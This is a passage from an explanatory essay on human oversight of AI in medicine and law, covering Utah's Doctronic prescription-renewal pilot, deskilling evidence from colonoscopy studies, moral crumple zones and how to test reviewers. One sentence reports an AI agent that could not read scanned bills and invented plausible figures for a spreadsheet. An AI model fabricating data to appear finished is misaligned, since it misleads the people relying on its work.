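The pilot also changes who answers for a prescription. Utah agreed not to discipline a Doctronic professional merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI authorised, as long as she had no direct contact with the patient or another provider. In the later phases, a prescription could therefore carry the name of a doctor who had never seen it, whereas sign-off would require her to review it first.

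Doctronic has taken out malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard of accountability as a doctor, according to Becker's Hospital Review. But its terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. Insurance covers only what a company is liable for, so if a court had upheld those terms, the policy would have paid an injured patient little. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, proposed that Doctronic delete the malpractice clause and stop applying the cap to its renewal decisions.

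### Whether a renewal is routine

The strongest opposition came from the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing. In a letter of 20 April, the board called for the pilot's immediate suspension and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment, because a doctor may need to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, or decide that the medicine no longer helps. Patients who keep renewing without that assessment could spend months or years on the wrong treatment.

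The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Officials noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, and said that practising medical specialists had reviewed the plan before launch. They saw no reason to suspend a pilot in which a doctor still approved every renewal. This answers the worry about immediate harm, but not the board's objection to the later phases, in which doctors would no longer approve every renewal.

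Officials addressed that objection more fully in the May memorandum, arguing that ordinary renewals are often less careful than the board described. A doctor covering for a colleague may work through a queue of requests with little individual review, and a Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency supply of some medicines without the prescriber's permission. If they are right, the fair comparison for the software is with a hurried doctor who has an incomplete record.

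The same memorandum concedes much of the board's point. Surescripts shows which medicines a patient collected, whereas a full medical record may also show falling kidney function, a recent pregnancy or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. A pharmacist can talk to patients in person and may remember them. Changes over time matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot targets. The officials recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their medical records or accept a free telehealth appointment, but let them decline both. They feared that a strict requirement would exclude people without a regular doctor, who might gain most from the service.

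They also defended the drug list by saying that it left out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, but then proposed laboratory checks for several medicines on it. Patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, would need a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill. For apixaban, rivaroxaban and the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, Doctronic would need current test results, and the software would have to ask about bleeding before each renewal and defer if the patient reported any. The officials wanted to remove flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, from the list. Clinical experts had reviewed the list before launch, so these proposals suggest that it is hard to decide in advance which renewals are routine, even drug by drug.

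The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, also raised concerns, writing to the board in June to ask it to press for strong safeguards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that by the summer, relations between the board and the state had improved enough for them to set up a joint working group.

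### What the first months of the pilot showed

In May, the state published results from the first five months, which Fierce Healthcare reports. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated or declined the other 28%. Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing, although the state has since begun an independent review.

Press reports of how often doctors agreed with the software differ because they use different measures:

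| Agreement rate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 91% | Recommended renewals that the first reviewing doctor accepted |
| 97% | Recommended renewals that either the first or a second doctor found appropriate |
| 99.2% | Treatment plans that matched a clinician's in Doctronic's earlier study of 500 urgent-care consultations |

The 91% figure is the most useful. A second doctor reviewed a renewal only when the first had asked for more information, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. The 99.2% figure concerns a different task, and Doctronic's founders were among the study's authors. The software recommended renewal for about 72 of every 100 requests. Of those 72, the first doctor wanted more information on six or seven, and neither doctor found renewal appropriate for about two, given the information available.

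None of these rates measures how often a renewal was medically right. The doctors judged each case on the information the software had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new diagnosis and it did not appear in the dispensing records, the software and the doctor could make the same mistake. A better test would compare the decisions with patients' full medical records, or track what happened to the patients.

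The doctors agreed with 69% of the software's clinical escalations and considered the other 31% overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response. This would save doctors' time, but the system might also approve some renewals that a doctor should examine.

The safety record is reassuring but limited. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a public status page, recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk from the disagreements it reported between the software and doctors as minor to moderate at most. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but officials thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. Officials did not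 yet have robust evidence of benefits because they had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. In October 2026, the Hungarian news site Origo reported in *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) that a doctor still had to approve every recommended renewal. The results therefore come from software under full review, although early press coverage described the pilot as AI working without doctors. The 12-month agreement ran until 24 October 2026 and could be extended once, by up to a year.

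Utah has meanwhile approved three similar trials, announced on 5 October and described in Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). August AI will offer another renewal service, Nolla Health will prescribe certain acne medicines, and Expect Fitness will draw up pelvic-floor exercise plans. In all three, a licensed professional will at first review the software's decisions. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that outside evaluators will help oversee the expanded programme. This addresses one weakness of the first pilot, in which the company's own doctors judged its product. But Utah has authorised new treatments by AI before the renewal pilot has produced any published results from unsupervised use.

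### A law firm built around software

Garfield Law, an English firm whose AI platform drafts simple court documents, is a possible legal equivalent. The Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised it in 2025, and its clients are pursuing unpaid debts. Debt recovery is a sensible area to automate because an unpaid invoice usually raises fewer legal questions than a medical negligence claim.

The firm automates drafting, but people still review the documents and its designated solicitors still answer for the work. It therefore resembles the first phase of the Doctronic pilot. It would be an example of software handling cases alone only if its solicitors let some documents go out unread and checked a sample of them afterwards.

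One problem with that change is that it would affect people who did not choose the software. Patients in Utah's pilot consent to Doctronic's service and can ask for a doctor instead, but a person who receives a court claim written by software has to respond even if the claim is wrong.

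## The view that tools should keep the expert working

Having professionals sign every output and leaving some cases to software both depend on people who can still do the work themselves. A doctor who reviews a diagnosis must be able to recognise a wrong one, and someone competent must take over the difficult cases that software defers. Professionals may lose that competence if software does too much of their work. Supporters of a third approach therefore want tools that help experts but leave them enough of the work to maintain their skills.

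In *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), David Autor, an economist at MIT, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, argue that tools should keep the expert working. They distinguish automation tools from collaboration tools. Automation tools, such as dishwashers and automatic gearboxes, work without oversight and make the user's skill unnecessary. Collaboration tools, such as stethoscopes and chainsaws, help only someone who already has the skill. Their term "collaboration" means roughly what others call augmentation.

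The main claim of this view is that a tool meant to automate a task, but unable to do so reliably, is also a poor aid to the expert. While it works, the expert has little to do, so her attention wanders and her skill fades. When it fails, she has to take over out of practice, with little help from a tool designed to replace her. A stethoscope doesn't cause this problem, because the doctor is listening and judging the whole time. It can also be useful without being perfect, whereas nobody would accept a gearbox that sometimes failed to change gear.

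### The autopilot and the head-up display

Autor and Manyika illustrate the difference with two cockpit systems. An autopilot flies the aircraft for most of a routine flight, but it can disconnect when it loses the data it needs, as happened on Air France flight 447 in 2009. A head-up display leaves the flying to the pilot. It is a transparent screen in her line of sight that combines direction, pitch, power and airspeed into a single symbol, the flight-path vector. Without it, she has to read several instruments and combine the readings mentally.

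If the display fails during a landing, the pilot loses some help but already has her hands on the controls and has been practising throughout. Autor and Manyika add that airlines have had fewer tail strikes (when the tail hits the runway) and burst tyres when pilots use the display than when the aircraft lands itself. They give no figures, and a fair comparison must account for the conditions in which pilots choose each method.

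Pilots typically use the display only at critical moments, such as take-off, approach and landing in poor visibility. An airliner with both systems therefore automates the long routine part of the flight and augments the pilot's skill when it matters most.

### Whether a tool can do both at once

Autor and Manyika write that AI can't automate and collaborate "at the same time in the same task". Yet they also say the two are "frequently packaged together", as in a word processor that checks grammar automatically while the writer composes. Both statements can be true only if "task" means a small step. Writing a letter involves both automation and collaboration, but checking the grammar and choosing the words are separate tasks.

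For a single step, the claim is nearly true by definition, since a person either performs the step or doesn't. It is more useful as a warning about steps that fall in between. If software writes a complete diagnosis that a doctor must verify, she hasn't done the reasoning but can't ignore it either.

Autor and Manyika praise AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot, because it explains its reasoning and doctors can potentially question and correct it in real time. In the g-AMIE trial, however, the doctor became involved only after the software had drafted the diagnosis. This fits Autor and Manyika's remark that whether an AI system automates or collaborates depends on how people design and use it.

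This view is compatible with dividing a workflow into steps, as long as the expert does the whole of each step that needs her skill.

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) tried such a division on a small scale. They gave data analysis work to Manus, an AI agent (software that carries out a series of actions on a computer). In their example, Manus failed because it couldn't find the right files. When a person collected the files first, Manus produced a correct spreadsheet and finished the analysis 68.7% faster than a person working alone.

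They suggest giving software the steps it can do reliably, such as cleaning a spreadsheet, and leaving people the steps that depend heavily on visual perception. Their own example shows that this is harder than it sounds, because most office workers would call finding a file routine.

### Help with a step compared with a finished draft

The main part of the same study, from October 2025, compares how people and AI agents do the same work. Wang and colleagues hired 48 freelancers through Upwork, three for each of 16 tasks. The tasks covered data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and included checking attendance records, predicting share prices and designing a logo. The researchers let the freelancers use any software and recorded their screens, mouse movements and keystrokes.

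About a quarter of the freelancers' workflows involved AI. People who used it for particular steps, such as asking ChatGPT for design ideas, worked 24.3% faster than people who used no AI. People who relied on it for the whole task worked 17.7% slower, partly because they spent time reviewing and debugging what it produced. Their sequence of steps matched that of people without AI by only 40.3%, compared with 76.8% for people who used it for particular steps.

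Wang and colleagues call the slower arrangement automation, but a person still checked and corrected the result. The slowdown is therefore better evidence about how long it takes to review software's work than about letting software finish cases alone.

It is also weak evidence. Three-quarters of the workflows with AI used it for single steps, which leaves only about three workflows in the slower group. The researchers didn't assign people to either method at random, and they suggest that less skilled workers may have been more likely to hand over a whole task. Those workers might have been slow anyway. None of the tasks came from a clinic or a law firm.

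The agents that worked alone took 88.3% less time than people on tasks that both completed, but their success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower. One agent that couldn't read scanned bills invented plausible figures and entered them in a spreadsheet. The open-source agent in the study ran on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since overtaken, so the error rates are probably out of date. Checking the agents' work might now take less time, unless the remaining errors are harder to find.

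### How long experts will be needed

Autor and Manyika expect that AI won't be ready to replace experts in any meaningful sense "for most of the next decade". Their argument depends on this forecast, because an expert needs to stay in practice only while she is the software's fail-safe. They see no reason for people to collaborate with a machine that needs no human fail-safe, such as a lift.

This view already looks too confident as a forecast of what software can do. Models have improved quickly since August 2025, and software with a European certificate can report some normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. The view looks more accurate about what institutions will allow, since even Utah's prescription pilot has still required a doctor to approve every renewal. The doctors there also questioned too many of the software's recommendations for it to meet Autor and Manyika's near-flawless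 standard for automation tools.

Li (2026) argues in *Metis AI* that some work on a computer resists automation because a particular person must bear responsibility for it, even if software could do it easily. One of Li's examples is planning treatment for a 72-year-old with advanced lung cancer whose family disagrees about the goals of care. An oncologist who commits to a plan takes responsibility for it, and Li argues that an algorithm can't, even if it recommends the same plan.

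Li calls such barriers durable but presents no data. Utah has relaxed one of them by agreeing not to discipline the doctor named on a renewal she never saw. The cancer example is stronger because part of the doctor's job is finding out what the patient wants, and the patient may only figure that out while talking to the doctor.

Rapid progress could also make the loss of skill worse for a while. An expert gets regular practice at taking over when software fails once in 20 cases, but almost none when it fails once in 2,000, and someone still has to handle that one case.

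### What happened to detection rates in Poland

The main evidence of skill loss in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025).

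Four Polish clinics introduced software in late 2021 that marked possible growths on the live colonoscopy image, as part of a trial that switched the software on for some days and off for others. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The same 19 doctors did both sets, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

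Before the software arrived, these doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they did so in 22.4%, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

If the software caused the fall, the study poses a problem for Autor and Manyika's view. The doctor held the instrument and watched the screen throughout, much like a pilot using a head-up display. But a head-up display shows the pilot information she still has to act on, whereas this software does part of the searching. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when similar software was running. Keeping experts at the controls may therefore not be enough to maintain their skill if the tool searches for them.

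There are several other possible explanations:

- **Workload:** Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they couldn't check whether people were rushing.
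- **Chance:** The two clinics with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls. Unusually high rates tend to drop back towards the average without any cause.
- **Different patients:** The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients, so the two groups may have differed in ways that the adjustment missed.

The speed of the change is also puzzling. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much over a few months for reasons unrelated to the software. By the same reasoning, three months of using the software would be unlikely to erode skills built over an average of 27.6 years. A lapse in attention is more plausible, and the researchers suggest that doctors may become less motivated and less focused when the software is off.

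It is also unclear how much the fall mattered to patients. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about six per 100 colonoscopies. The doctors found six cancers before and eight afterwards, too few to compare.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials of this software may have made AI look more useful than it is, because exposure to it had made doctors worse when they worked without it. After the software arrived, the detection rate was 25.3% on days with AI and 22.4% on days without it. Both rates were below the 28.4% recorded before it arrived.

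### A Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss

In June 2026, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues published the closest thing to a replication, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Detection by experienced doctors hardly changed between the two phases without AI.

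| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 19 | 6 |
| When they worked without AI again | On some days, while still using AI on others | After AI had been removed |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Detection before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% |
| Detection without AI afterwards | 22.4% | 27.2% |

Both studies may be right. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill could be temporary, appearing while doctors alternate between working with and without AI and fading once the software is gone. The choice of measure could also explain the difference. A count of polyps of 5 mm or more would not show a decline if the Polish doctors were mostly missing very small growths, which would fit the steady number of advanced adenomas.

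The Norwegian trial does not rule out a loss either. Its confidence interval for experienced doctors runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. The software also made no clear difference to these doctors while they were using it. If they mostly ignored it, they had little chance to become dependent on it. The two studies share an author, Yuichi Mori, so they are not fully independent.

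The seven less experienced doctors' detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while the software was on, then dropped to 36.3% once it was off. After adjustment for differences between patients, the last figure was no better than the first. The software helped them find polyps, but they apparently didn't learn to find more without it. Some did few colonoscopies in the last phase (one did only 14), so the trial could have missed a small lasting benefit.

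### Normal X-rays and document review

The worry about radiologists and lawyers rests on predictions. Nash and colleagues warn that radiologists who stop seeing normal images may lose confidence in calling an image normal. Trainees could lose even more, since recognising a normal image is an essential skill that some people consider harder than spotting disease. Nash and colleagues don't measure either effect.

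However, a cautious system would clear only 28% to 67% of normal images, so radiologists would still read plenty of them. If half of 1,000 X-rays were normal, the software would clear 140 to 335 of the normal ones and leave radiologists the other 165 to 360. Those would probably be less obviously normal, so a trainee might see too few straightforward examples to learn what normal usually looks like.

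In law, a similar worry applies to document review, in which junior lawyers sort through many files to find those relevant to a case. In an article for Conventus Law, Sam Bock describes this work as training in how to think. It exposes juniors to questions of relevance and privilege (the right to keep some communications with lawyers out of court) and to how scattered documents form a story. If software does the sorting, juniors may become good at interpreting its results but less confident in building the reasoning behind them.

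Bock works in marketing at Relativity, a legal software company, and offers no data. English courts have accepted document-sorting software since 2016, so researchers could compare lawyers who trained at firms that adopted it early with those who trained elsewhere. They would need to measure more than speed at document review, since lawyers may no longer need that skill.

Autor and Manyika extend the prediction to every profession that people learn by doing. Research assistants and trainee surgeons become experts through tasks that software may soon take over. An employer has little reason to keep paying for that practice, especially if the trained person can leave for a competitor.

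### Keeping skills in practice

Some researchers think doctors should aim to keep only certain skills. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that doctors may be shifting their effort to other parts of the work. If software watches for growths, a doctor can concentrate on exposing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. They compare this to using a calculator, and think it becomes unsafe only if a hospital fails to preserve the skills people need when the software is missing or wrong.

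The Polish study didn't measure whether doctors had improved at anything else, so it can't show whether they had shifted their effort elsewhere or just reduced it. In their published reply to the letter, Budzyń and colleagues describe their work as hypothesis-generating and call for better trials.

Van de Sande and colleagues propose regular practice with AI switched off. The Polish clinics were already doing nearly half of their colonoscopies without the software after it arrived, and detection still fell. If AI caused that fall, alternating between work with and without it is not enough. Doctors might need longer periods without AI, or feedback on what they missed. Norwegian doctors kept up their detection rates after they stopped using the software altogether, which offers some support for longer periods, but nobody has directly compared longer breaks from AI with frequent alternation.

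They also want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately. This would reveal a loss of skill that an overall average could hide, though it would not prevent one. A hospital would need a lot of data to judge individual doctors. In the Polish study, each doctor did an average of 34 colonoscopies without AI in the later period, and the researchers considered the numbers too small for reliable conclusions about any one doctor.

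Nash and colleagues suggest randomly mixing some normal X-rays back into radiologists' lists. The images that radiologists read for audit sampling could also serve this purpose. Trainees could study selected sets of normal images, or write second reports on X-rays that the software had cleared.

Another proposal is to make people think before they see the software's answer. Budzyń and colleagues mention such "cognitive forcing" techniques as a possible remedy but don't test them. Bock similarly recommends that lawyers sketch their own argument before asking AI for one, then compare the two. A radiologist could also read the scan first. This keeps the expert practising the judgement step, but it gives up much of the time the software might have saved.

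Researchers disagree most about trainees. Pedersen and colleagues would give colonoscopy software to trainees first, because they gain most from it. In another letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry that trainees will learn to look for the software's markings instead of searching the bowel systematically. They recommend formal tests of competence and sessions without AI.

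Those sessions could put patients at risk. In Norway, less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in about eight more patients per 100 when the software was on. A hospital that switches it off for training may therefore miss more polyps. Van de Sande and colleagues would also allow practice on simulations, which avoids that risk, but they cite no evidence that it maintains doctors' ability to find polyps in real patients.

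## The view that human sign-off assigns blame without giving control

Even a well-practised expert can't catch and stop errors if she has no time to check the output or no power to reject it. Critics of sign-off argue that organisations often put people in this position, and that when something goes wrong, the person who signed takes the blame while the people who designed, bought and installed the software largely escape it.

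### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named the problem after the part of a car that folds up in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person closest to the technology protects it by taking the blame when it fails, even if she had little control over what it did.

One of Elish's main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But no instrument showed them the water level in the steam generator, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the trouble began, but kept the reactor running. Two weeks after the accident, a front-page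 headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it "primarily on human error".

Safety certification can also shift blame onto the person in charge. Under American standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take control. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot is left to blame. The same could happen with medical software if its manufacturer sells it as advice for a doctor to consider, because the doctor is then responsible for rejecting bad advice before it reaches a patient.

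Elish studied a few famous accidents and their press coverage, so her article can't show how often this happens. She also describes a medical case in which it didn't happen. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. Its screen indicated that no dose had been delivered, so technicians gave another. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that the public heard about the overdoses only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and that the technicians had no sign of a malfunction except patients' complaints of pain.

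On this account, people are easiest to blame when they could in principle have noticed the problem. Sign-off puts every reviewer in that position because the output reaches her before it takes effect.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published a preliminary report two months later. Elish uses it to describe two failures in the software:

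- **Recognition:** The system that detects and classifies things around the car registered the woman as an object but did not recognise her as a pedestrian.
- **Braking:** The car was a modified Volvo with its own driver-assistance features, but these were off whenever Uber's software was driving. Elish cites a press analysis that expected the Volvo's own system to have stopped the car in time.

The safety driver also failed to brake in time. Video from inside the car shows her glancing down until just before the impact. She may have been looking at the touchscreen used to monitor the system, which was part of her job, but police said she had been streaming a television programme, according to Reuters.

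The local police chief blamed the driver before investigators had described the software failures. In an interview published eight days after the crash, he said that Uber was probably not at fault and that he might seek charges against her. Prosecutors later charged her with negligent homicide, as Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) report in *Unsafe at any AUC*.

The driver had a brake pedal and a steering wheel, and someone watching the road might have seen the woman and stopped or slowed down. That makes the driver less of a pure crumple zone than the operators at Three Mile Island, whose instruments misled them. But she could not have made the software recognise a pedestrian, and Uber had turned off the car's own emergency braking. With that braking on, a moment's inattention would probably have mattered much less.

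The job was also a poor one to give a person. Kroll and colleagues, like Autor and Manyika, argue that people make poor backups for automation because their attention slips. Google had reportedly moved away from this arrangement by 2016, after deciding that it could not reasonably solve the problem of handing control back to a driver at difficult moments. If people do make poor backups, a more conscientious driver in Tempe would have reduced the risk, but other drivers would still have looked away at times, and prosecuting one of them does little to prevent that.

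### A nurse blamed for a chatbot's mistake

Kroll and colleagues draw on disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to argue that organisations using AI are repeating many of the same mistakes. One is leaving a difficult design decision to the system's operator, then calling any bad outcome misuse.

In their medical example, a chatbot recommends a drug the patient shouldn't take. People blame the nurse rather than the chatbot for not catching the error, because checking its output has become her job. The example is hypothetical, but the gaps in the dispensing records used in Utah's pilot show how a similar case could arise. A nurse who saw only those records could read the entire recommendation and still approve a drug dangerous for a patient with failing kidneys.

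Kroll and colleagues add that professionals often have to "repair" a tool by closing the gap between its rigid rules and their own judgement, while the tool hides the information they need. The hospital may have assumed the nurse would deal with any problems, and so never asked whether the chatbot suited the ward.

Factory owners once blamed injured workers in much the same way. Kroll and colleagues quote a 1915 recommendation to design machines that won't continue until the worker performs the safety step. Legal software could similarly block submission of a document until the lawyer had opened every decision it cites. This would keep her from forgetting to open one, but it wouldn't ensure that she read it.

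### Rules that make a bad tool look safe

The critics discussed so far are concerned with unfair blame. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, is more concerned about the people on whom the software is used. He surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight and argues that they wrongly assume people can oversee the algorithms.

His argument has two steps. First, evidence primarily from experiments on reviewers suggests that people mostly can't perform the checks these policies require. Second, the requirement still reassures people. An agency can adopt a faulty or controversial tool, point to the official who reviews each decision, and avoid questions about whether it should be using the tool. A useless safeguard can therefore be worse than none, because without it the agency might have had to fix the tool or give it up.

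*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a case from Michigan that supports part of this argument. The state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect fraudulent benefit claims. Without human involvement, MIDAS accused people of fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes they often didn't check, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds if they didn't reply. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% in cases a person had reviewed.

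The reviewers seem to have helped a great deal, which counts against the claim that people can't oversee software, although their cases may have differed from the others. But a process that is wrong 44% of the time is still far too unreliable for accusing people of fraud. After a class action, the state promised to involve a person in every fraud decision. That promise alone would not have repaired the software, which is Green's complaint.

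Green's argument applies less directly to doctors and lawyers because he studied government decisions. A doctor usually has more training and more freedom to disagree than an official working through a queue of cases. The doctors in the g-AMIE trial used that freedom, but their edits didn't make the diagnoses more accurate, so freedom to disagree with the software is not enough to ensure that human review improves accuracy.

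### The jobs a person in the loop can do

A "human in the loop" is a person involved in a particular decision that software would otherwise make alone. Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers often require one without saying what she is for. They identify nine roles, which can overlap:

| Role | What the person is there to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, adapt the output to an individual or counter bias | A doctor adjusts a risk estimate that assumes transfusions, for a patient who refuses them |
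| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | A radiologist reads scans during a software outage |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | A judge explains a sentence |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person affected | An oncologist discusses whether to stop treatment |
| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | A solicitor signs a court document |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risk | A hospital marks each letter "reviewed by a clinician" |
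| Friction | Slow the system down | A lawyer approves debt claims one at a time |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job | A firm keeps its reviewers to avoid redundancies |
| Interface | Connect the system to its users | A nurse helps a patient answer the software's questions |

A workflow has to specify the human's role because each role requires something different. To correct errors in X-ray reports, a radiologist needs the image and enough time to read it. To explain the result to a worried patient, she needs to meet the patient. If her role is to slow the process down, she should work slowly, but a hospital that wants her to clear a backlog will see slowness as a failure. Nobody can tell whether adding her has worked unless her purpose is stated.

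Crootof and colleagues suspect that many people in the loop are only stand-ins. They have no count to support this, but their explanation is plausible. Lawmakers tend to compare what people and machines are each good at, then add a person to make up for the machine's weaknesses, without considering how the machine changes the person's work.

### How defenders of sign-off reply

Defenders of sign-off can accept all of these cases and still argue that the fault lay in how Uber and the Michigan agency defined the human role, not in sign-off itself. In their view, a better-defined role could have given a person real control. They can also argue that removing sign-off could create the "responsibility gaps" described in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), where an automated system does harm and nobody can properly answer for it. Researchers responded to this concern by developing the idea of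 "meaningful human control", to work out how much influence over an action, and awareness of it, a person needs.

Abandoning sign-off also looks unlikely in practice. The Social Science Research Council reports that requirements for human involvement have kept spreading through sector-specific bills in 2026, and that Washington has passed one requiring physician review.

Crootof and colleagues favour neither people nor software in general, but defenders can use their standard that a person may fairly bear responsibility for a final decision if she has the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make it. Judgement is hard to inspect directly, so it makes sense to test performance instead. Green similarly wants agencies to produce evidence that their proposed oversight works, and to submit it to public review, before they adopt the software.

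This gives four conditions that a hospital or law firm can check for a particular job:

| Condition | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Time | Measure how long a careful review takes and multiply by the caseload |
| Authority | Confirm that the reviewer can change or reject an output, and look at what happened when reviewers did |
| Information | Take mistakes the software has made and see whether the reviewer's screen would have revealed them |
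| Tested performance | Plant known errors in ordinary work and count how many the reviewer catches |

**Time** is the easiest to check. If a careful review of a prescription renewal takes four minutes, a doctor can do 15 an hour. A target of 60 an hour would show that her employer doesn't expect careful reviews. In Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green says that the people overseeing Gmail's spam protection also have many cases and a tight schedule.

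Reviewers need authority in practice as well as on paper. Kroll and colleagues note that being allowed to raise a concern doesn't prevent an accident unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to act on it. A hospital could make a reviewer's rejection final unless a named senior doctor overrules it in writing. It should also give reviewers options that those in the g-AMIE study lacked, such as calling an ambulance.

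Information must be easy to see as well as available. In 2017 the American destroyer USS *John McCain* collided with another ship, killing ten sailors, after its crew transferred steering control to the wrong station without realising it. The display showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. Crootof and colleagues report that the Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same navigation system.

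**Tested performance** shows whether the other three are enough. Suppose a firm plants 20 errors and its reviewer catches 12. If the software makes 5 errors in every 100 documents, and they are as hard to spot as the planted ones, about 2 in every 100 signed documents will still be wrong. The firm must then decide whether that is acceptable. It should run the test under a normal workload, since people who know they are being tested will probably look harder.

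A solicitor checking citations does well on the first three conditions if her firm allows enough time. She can reject any sentence and look up every case. But few people would know how many false citations she misses until a court finds one. The doctors in the first phase of Utah's pilot have clear authority but weaker information. Their rates of agreement with the software don't measure how many dangerous renewals they would catch.

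In the pilot's later phases, a doctor named on a renewal she never saw would meet none of the conditions. Utah has promised not to discipline her merely for being named. This fits the critics' view that blame should follow control, but it leaves open who should be responsible for the prescription instead. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes moving liability from the people in the loop to those outside it, whose choices shape the product.

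The defenders' reply works better for some jobs than for others. A hospital can give a doctor more time to review a written plan, add the missing records to her screen and test her again. More time would not have helped the Tempe driver, whose task was to stay alert while the car drove itself. If people fail when tested on a job like the driver's, however well the employer designs it, the employer shouldn't rely on them as the safeguard or blame them when that safeguard fails.

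## Can routine cases be identified in advance?

Software can safely finish cases alone only if those cases can be identified before a person looks at them. The usual method is deferral, in which the software passes the other cases to a person. No deferral rule sorts cases perfectly, but a hospital or law firm can choose one that accounts for the likely harm of deferring too few cases or too many, then check a sample of the cases the software finished to estimate how many were wrong.

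### The deferral rule

The software should take a case when:

*expected harm if the software decides < expected harm if a person decides + cost of the person's time*

Expected harm is the probability of each possible mistake multiplied by the damage it would do, added up over all the mistakes. It appears on both sides of the comparison because radiologists and lawyers miss things too. A person's time is worth what she could have done instead, so it is worth more in a hospital with a long queue.

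To illustrate the rule with invented figures, suppose that missing an abnormality does as much harm as wasting 1,000 X-ray readings, and that a radiologist misses 5% of abnormalities. The software is about to report an X-ray as normal, but the X-ray has a probability *p* of being abnormal. Ignoring false alarms, the expected harm is 1,000*p* if the software decides and 50*p* + 1 if the radiologist does, where the 1 is for her time. The software should therefore decide only if *p* is below 1 in 950, or about 0.1%. If a miss were only a tenth as harmful, the limit would rise to about 1%.

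The limit therefore depends heavily on how bad a miss would be, which is a medical judgement. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* notes that missing a collapsed lung or a possible tumour is much riskier than asking for an unnecessary second look. A rule that treated all mistakes as equally serious would clear too many X-rays.

### How software learns when to defer

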